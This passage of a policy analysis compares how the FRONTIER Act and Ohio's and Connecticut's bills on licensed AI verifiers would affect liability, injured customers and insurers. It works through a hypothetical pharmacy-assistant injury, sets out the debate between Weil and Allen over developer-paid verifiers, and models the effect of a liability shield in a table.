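The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, concerns much larger losses. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, lists supporters from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. IVOs would assess developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A fault in an ordinary customer-service agent would fall far outside this system.

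Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which is not law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called it the least prescriptive of three serious proposals in Congress and said none would override stronger state laws. An earlier discussion draft would have overridden some state laws for three years. Hashim and colleagues also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Insurers may therefore see audits of the largest developers before Connecticut approves its first IVO.

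Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest justified a chance to fix the problem. If an IVO verified 100 products and each had a 1% yearly chance of causing such a harm, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so even a good IVO would soon depend on the exception. In Connecticut, a harm is grounds for the department to revoke its approval only if it reveals a material weakness in the IVO's methods, though the department may also revoke approval on other grounds.

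Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could keep its licence after a model proved too dangerous if the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing. Insurers would also benefit if they could see the reports.

### One injury under two laws

Suppose a pharmacy chain's AI assistant tells a customer that she can safely take a painkiller with her blood thinner. She suffers internal bleeding that costs her $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages. An IVO had verified the assistant for the risk of dangerous drug advice. A month before the injury, the chain replaced the underlying model, and its own tests showed that dangerous answers to questions about drug combinations had risen from one in 1,000 to four in 1,000. The chain decided the higher rate was still acceptable.

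In Connecticut, she would have to prove it more likely than not that the pharmacy was careless and that this caused her injury. Her lawyer could argue that a careful pharmacy would have kept the old model. Three of every four dangerous answers would not have happened under the old model, so there is about a 75% chance that the change caused her injury. The pharmacy could show the jury its verification, but the jury could still find for her.

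The pharmacy could not use the verification at all if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or ignored a correction the IVO required. This rule may be awkward to apply, because a judge might have to decide whether the pharmacy was reckless before the jury had heard the evidence.

In Ohio, she would first have to overcome the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard than more likely than not. She would also have to prove that her injury resulted from one of six kinds of misconduct, rather than from carelessness alone. The six include intentional or reckless behaviour, misleading the IVO, and failing to tell it about a change in the risk.

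If the pharmacy hid its test results from the IVO, she has an argument, but she would also have to show that the IVO would have acted on them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it would have made the pharmacy go back to the old model. Multiplying this by the 75% gives a 60% chance that the concealment caused her injury, which would be enough under the ordinary standard of proof but probably not under Ohio's. If the pharmacy had reported the results and the IVO had accepted them, she would probably lose, even if having a pharmacist check such answers would have been cheap.

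The Ohio bill also protects companies that use a verified product, and only misconduct by the company being sued counts. If the assistant's developer had lied to obtain the verification and the pharmacy did not know, the pharmacy could apparently keep the presumption under the bill's wording. The customer could sue the developer instead, but that would not help her much if the developer had gone bankrupt.

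Neither law helps much with the financial losses that office agents usually cause. The Ohio presumption applies only to personal injury and property damage. Connecticut's law goes further and makes an IVO's verification admissible "solely" in private lawsuits over those two kinds of harm. If the assistant leaked the customer's prescriptions, the pharmacy apparently could not show a court that an IVO had verified its privacy controls, although it could ordinarily use other certificates as evidence of care. Read literally, the restriction might prevent an insurer from citing a lapsed verification in a dispute with its own customer. Courts may well read it more narrowly, but an insurer in Connecticut should not rely on that.

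### The case for licensed verifiers, and Weil's objection

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea behind IVOs, which she called "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a version called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom turned his version into model legislation. In Weil's summary, they argue that officials understand advanced AI less well than developers do, and that rules written into law go out of date. They also argue that private verifiers can hire specialists and change their tests quickly, and that competition should make verifiers improve.

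Fathom made a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, stressing that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Licensing verifiers has an advantage over a law that prescribes one test. A statute written in 2024 might not have covered attacks hidden in the emails an AI agent reads, whereas an IVO could have added a test for them within weeks.

Weil agrees that private experts should do most of this work, but he objects to letting developers choose and pay those experts, an arrangement he compares to that of the credit-rating agencies. He also doubts that licensing would solve the problem, because a government that could reliably spot a lenient verifier would already have much of the expertise that IVOs were supposed to supply.

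A liability shield makes this worse, in Weil's view, because it leaves developers with "a narrow incentive to do only what earns the shield". Suppose a $60,000 safeguard would prevent $200,000 of expected injuries each year, but no IVO requires it. A developer that expects to pay for 60% of those injuries saves $120,000 by installing the safeguard, so it has a financial reason to install it. If the shield reduces the developer's share to 15%, it saves only $30,000 and no longer has that reason. An IVO could require the safeguard, but only if it had thought of it, and the developer may know about the danger long before the IVO does.

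Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, replies that rating agencies had no supervisor, while IVOs would need a public licence. He adds that the Connecticut and Ohio measures both forbid an IVO's staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they verify, and that Ohio's would withdraw the presumption from a company that misled its IVO. Fathom, which wrote the model for the legislation Allen is defending, funded his paper, as the paper discloses.

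Neither Ohio's bill nor Connecticut's text contains the ban on shareholdings that he describes in his reply. The ban in Ohio's bill applies to the state's advisory council, and the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the attorney general. Connecticut asks applicants to submit their own independence policies. He also overstates the contrast with rating agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised certain agencies since the 1970s, and federal rules used their ratings to decide how much capital some financial firms needed. Those ratings carried legal weight, much as a verification would in Ohio, which gave issuers another reason to want good ones.

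Allen is more convincing when he compares IVOs with ordinary audit requirements. Illinois and New York require outside audits of frontier developers but do not license the auditors or set standards for their independence. A licence the state can revoke is better than that, though it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

His remaining argument is that insurers would check an IVO's work instead of trusting it, because their own money would still be at risk. That is plausible where a verification is only evidence, as in Connecticut, but much less so under a strong shield, because the shield also protects the insurer.

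### Does a shield help insurers?

Suppose a company has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 million injury, and courts would normally make it pay in 60% of such cases. A shield reduces that share to 15%. If the company then takes less care, the chance of an injury might double.

| | No shield | Shield, same care | Shield, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $1 million injury | 2% | 2% | 4% |
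| Share of injuries the company must pay for | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Liability insurer's expected claims | $12,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected harm the company does not pay for | $8,000 | $17,000 | $34,000 |

The liability insurer's expected claims fall by half, although injuries have doubled. Injuries would have to more than quadruple from their original level before its claims exceeded the original $12,000. Weil's objection may therefore be right and still give liability insurers no reason to oppose a shield. They would also gain from an overly lenient IVO, as long as its verifications still counted in court.

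Other insurers would lose money because of the shield. In the pharmacy example, the customer's health insurer might pay for her treatment and then try to recover the money from the pharmacy. If the shield blocks her claim, it would normally block the health insurer's claim too. Many large insurance groups sell both liability and property cover, so a shield could move losses from one part of their business to another.

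The liability insurer's gain may not last either. Competitors would offer lower premiums once they saw fewer claims, and some companies would decide they no longer needed much cover. Insurers would also learn less about which AI systems cause harm, because injured people would bring fewer claims.

A shield can also create correlated losses. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies like the one in the last column, all verified by the same IVO. If one verified product causes a serious injury and Ohio's attorney general revokes the IVO's licence, all 500 could lose the presumption for later injuries. The insurer's expected claims would then rise from $3 million to $12 million a year, after it had already fixed its premiums. An insurer in Ohio would need to limit how many of its customers relied on one IVO, just as it limits how many depend on one foundation model.

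The SAFETY Act's method would suit insurers better in some ways. With a cap, an insurer knows the most it could have to pay, and the insurance requirement ensures some money for victims. Below the cap, the company is still liable and the insurer still has a reason to check its precautions, at least if the company doesn't also have the stronger presumption. The weakness is that neither would pay for harm above the cap, so a $50 million cap would be bad for the public if the system could cause billions of dollars of damage.

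Legislators can also leave liability rules unchanged and encourage insurers to use verification when they set prices. CSIS suggests California's elected insurance commissioner could press insurers to offer lower premiums, or to restore AI cover, for verified systems. This would avoid Weil's objection to shields, since companies would still owe the same compensation. But the commissioner should first ask for evidence that verified systems produce fewer or smaller claims. If they don't, the insurer's other customers would pay for the discount.
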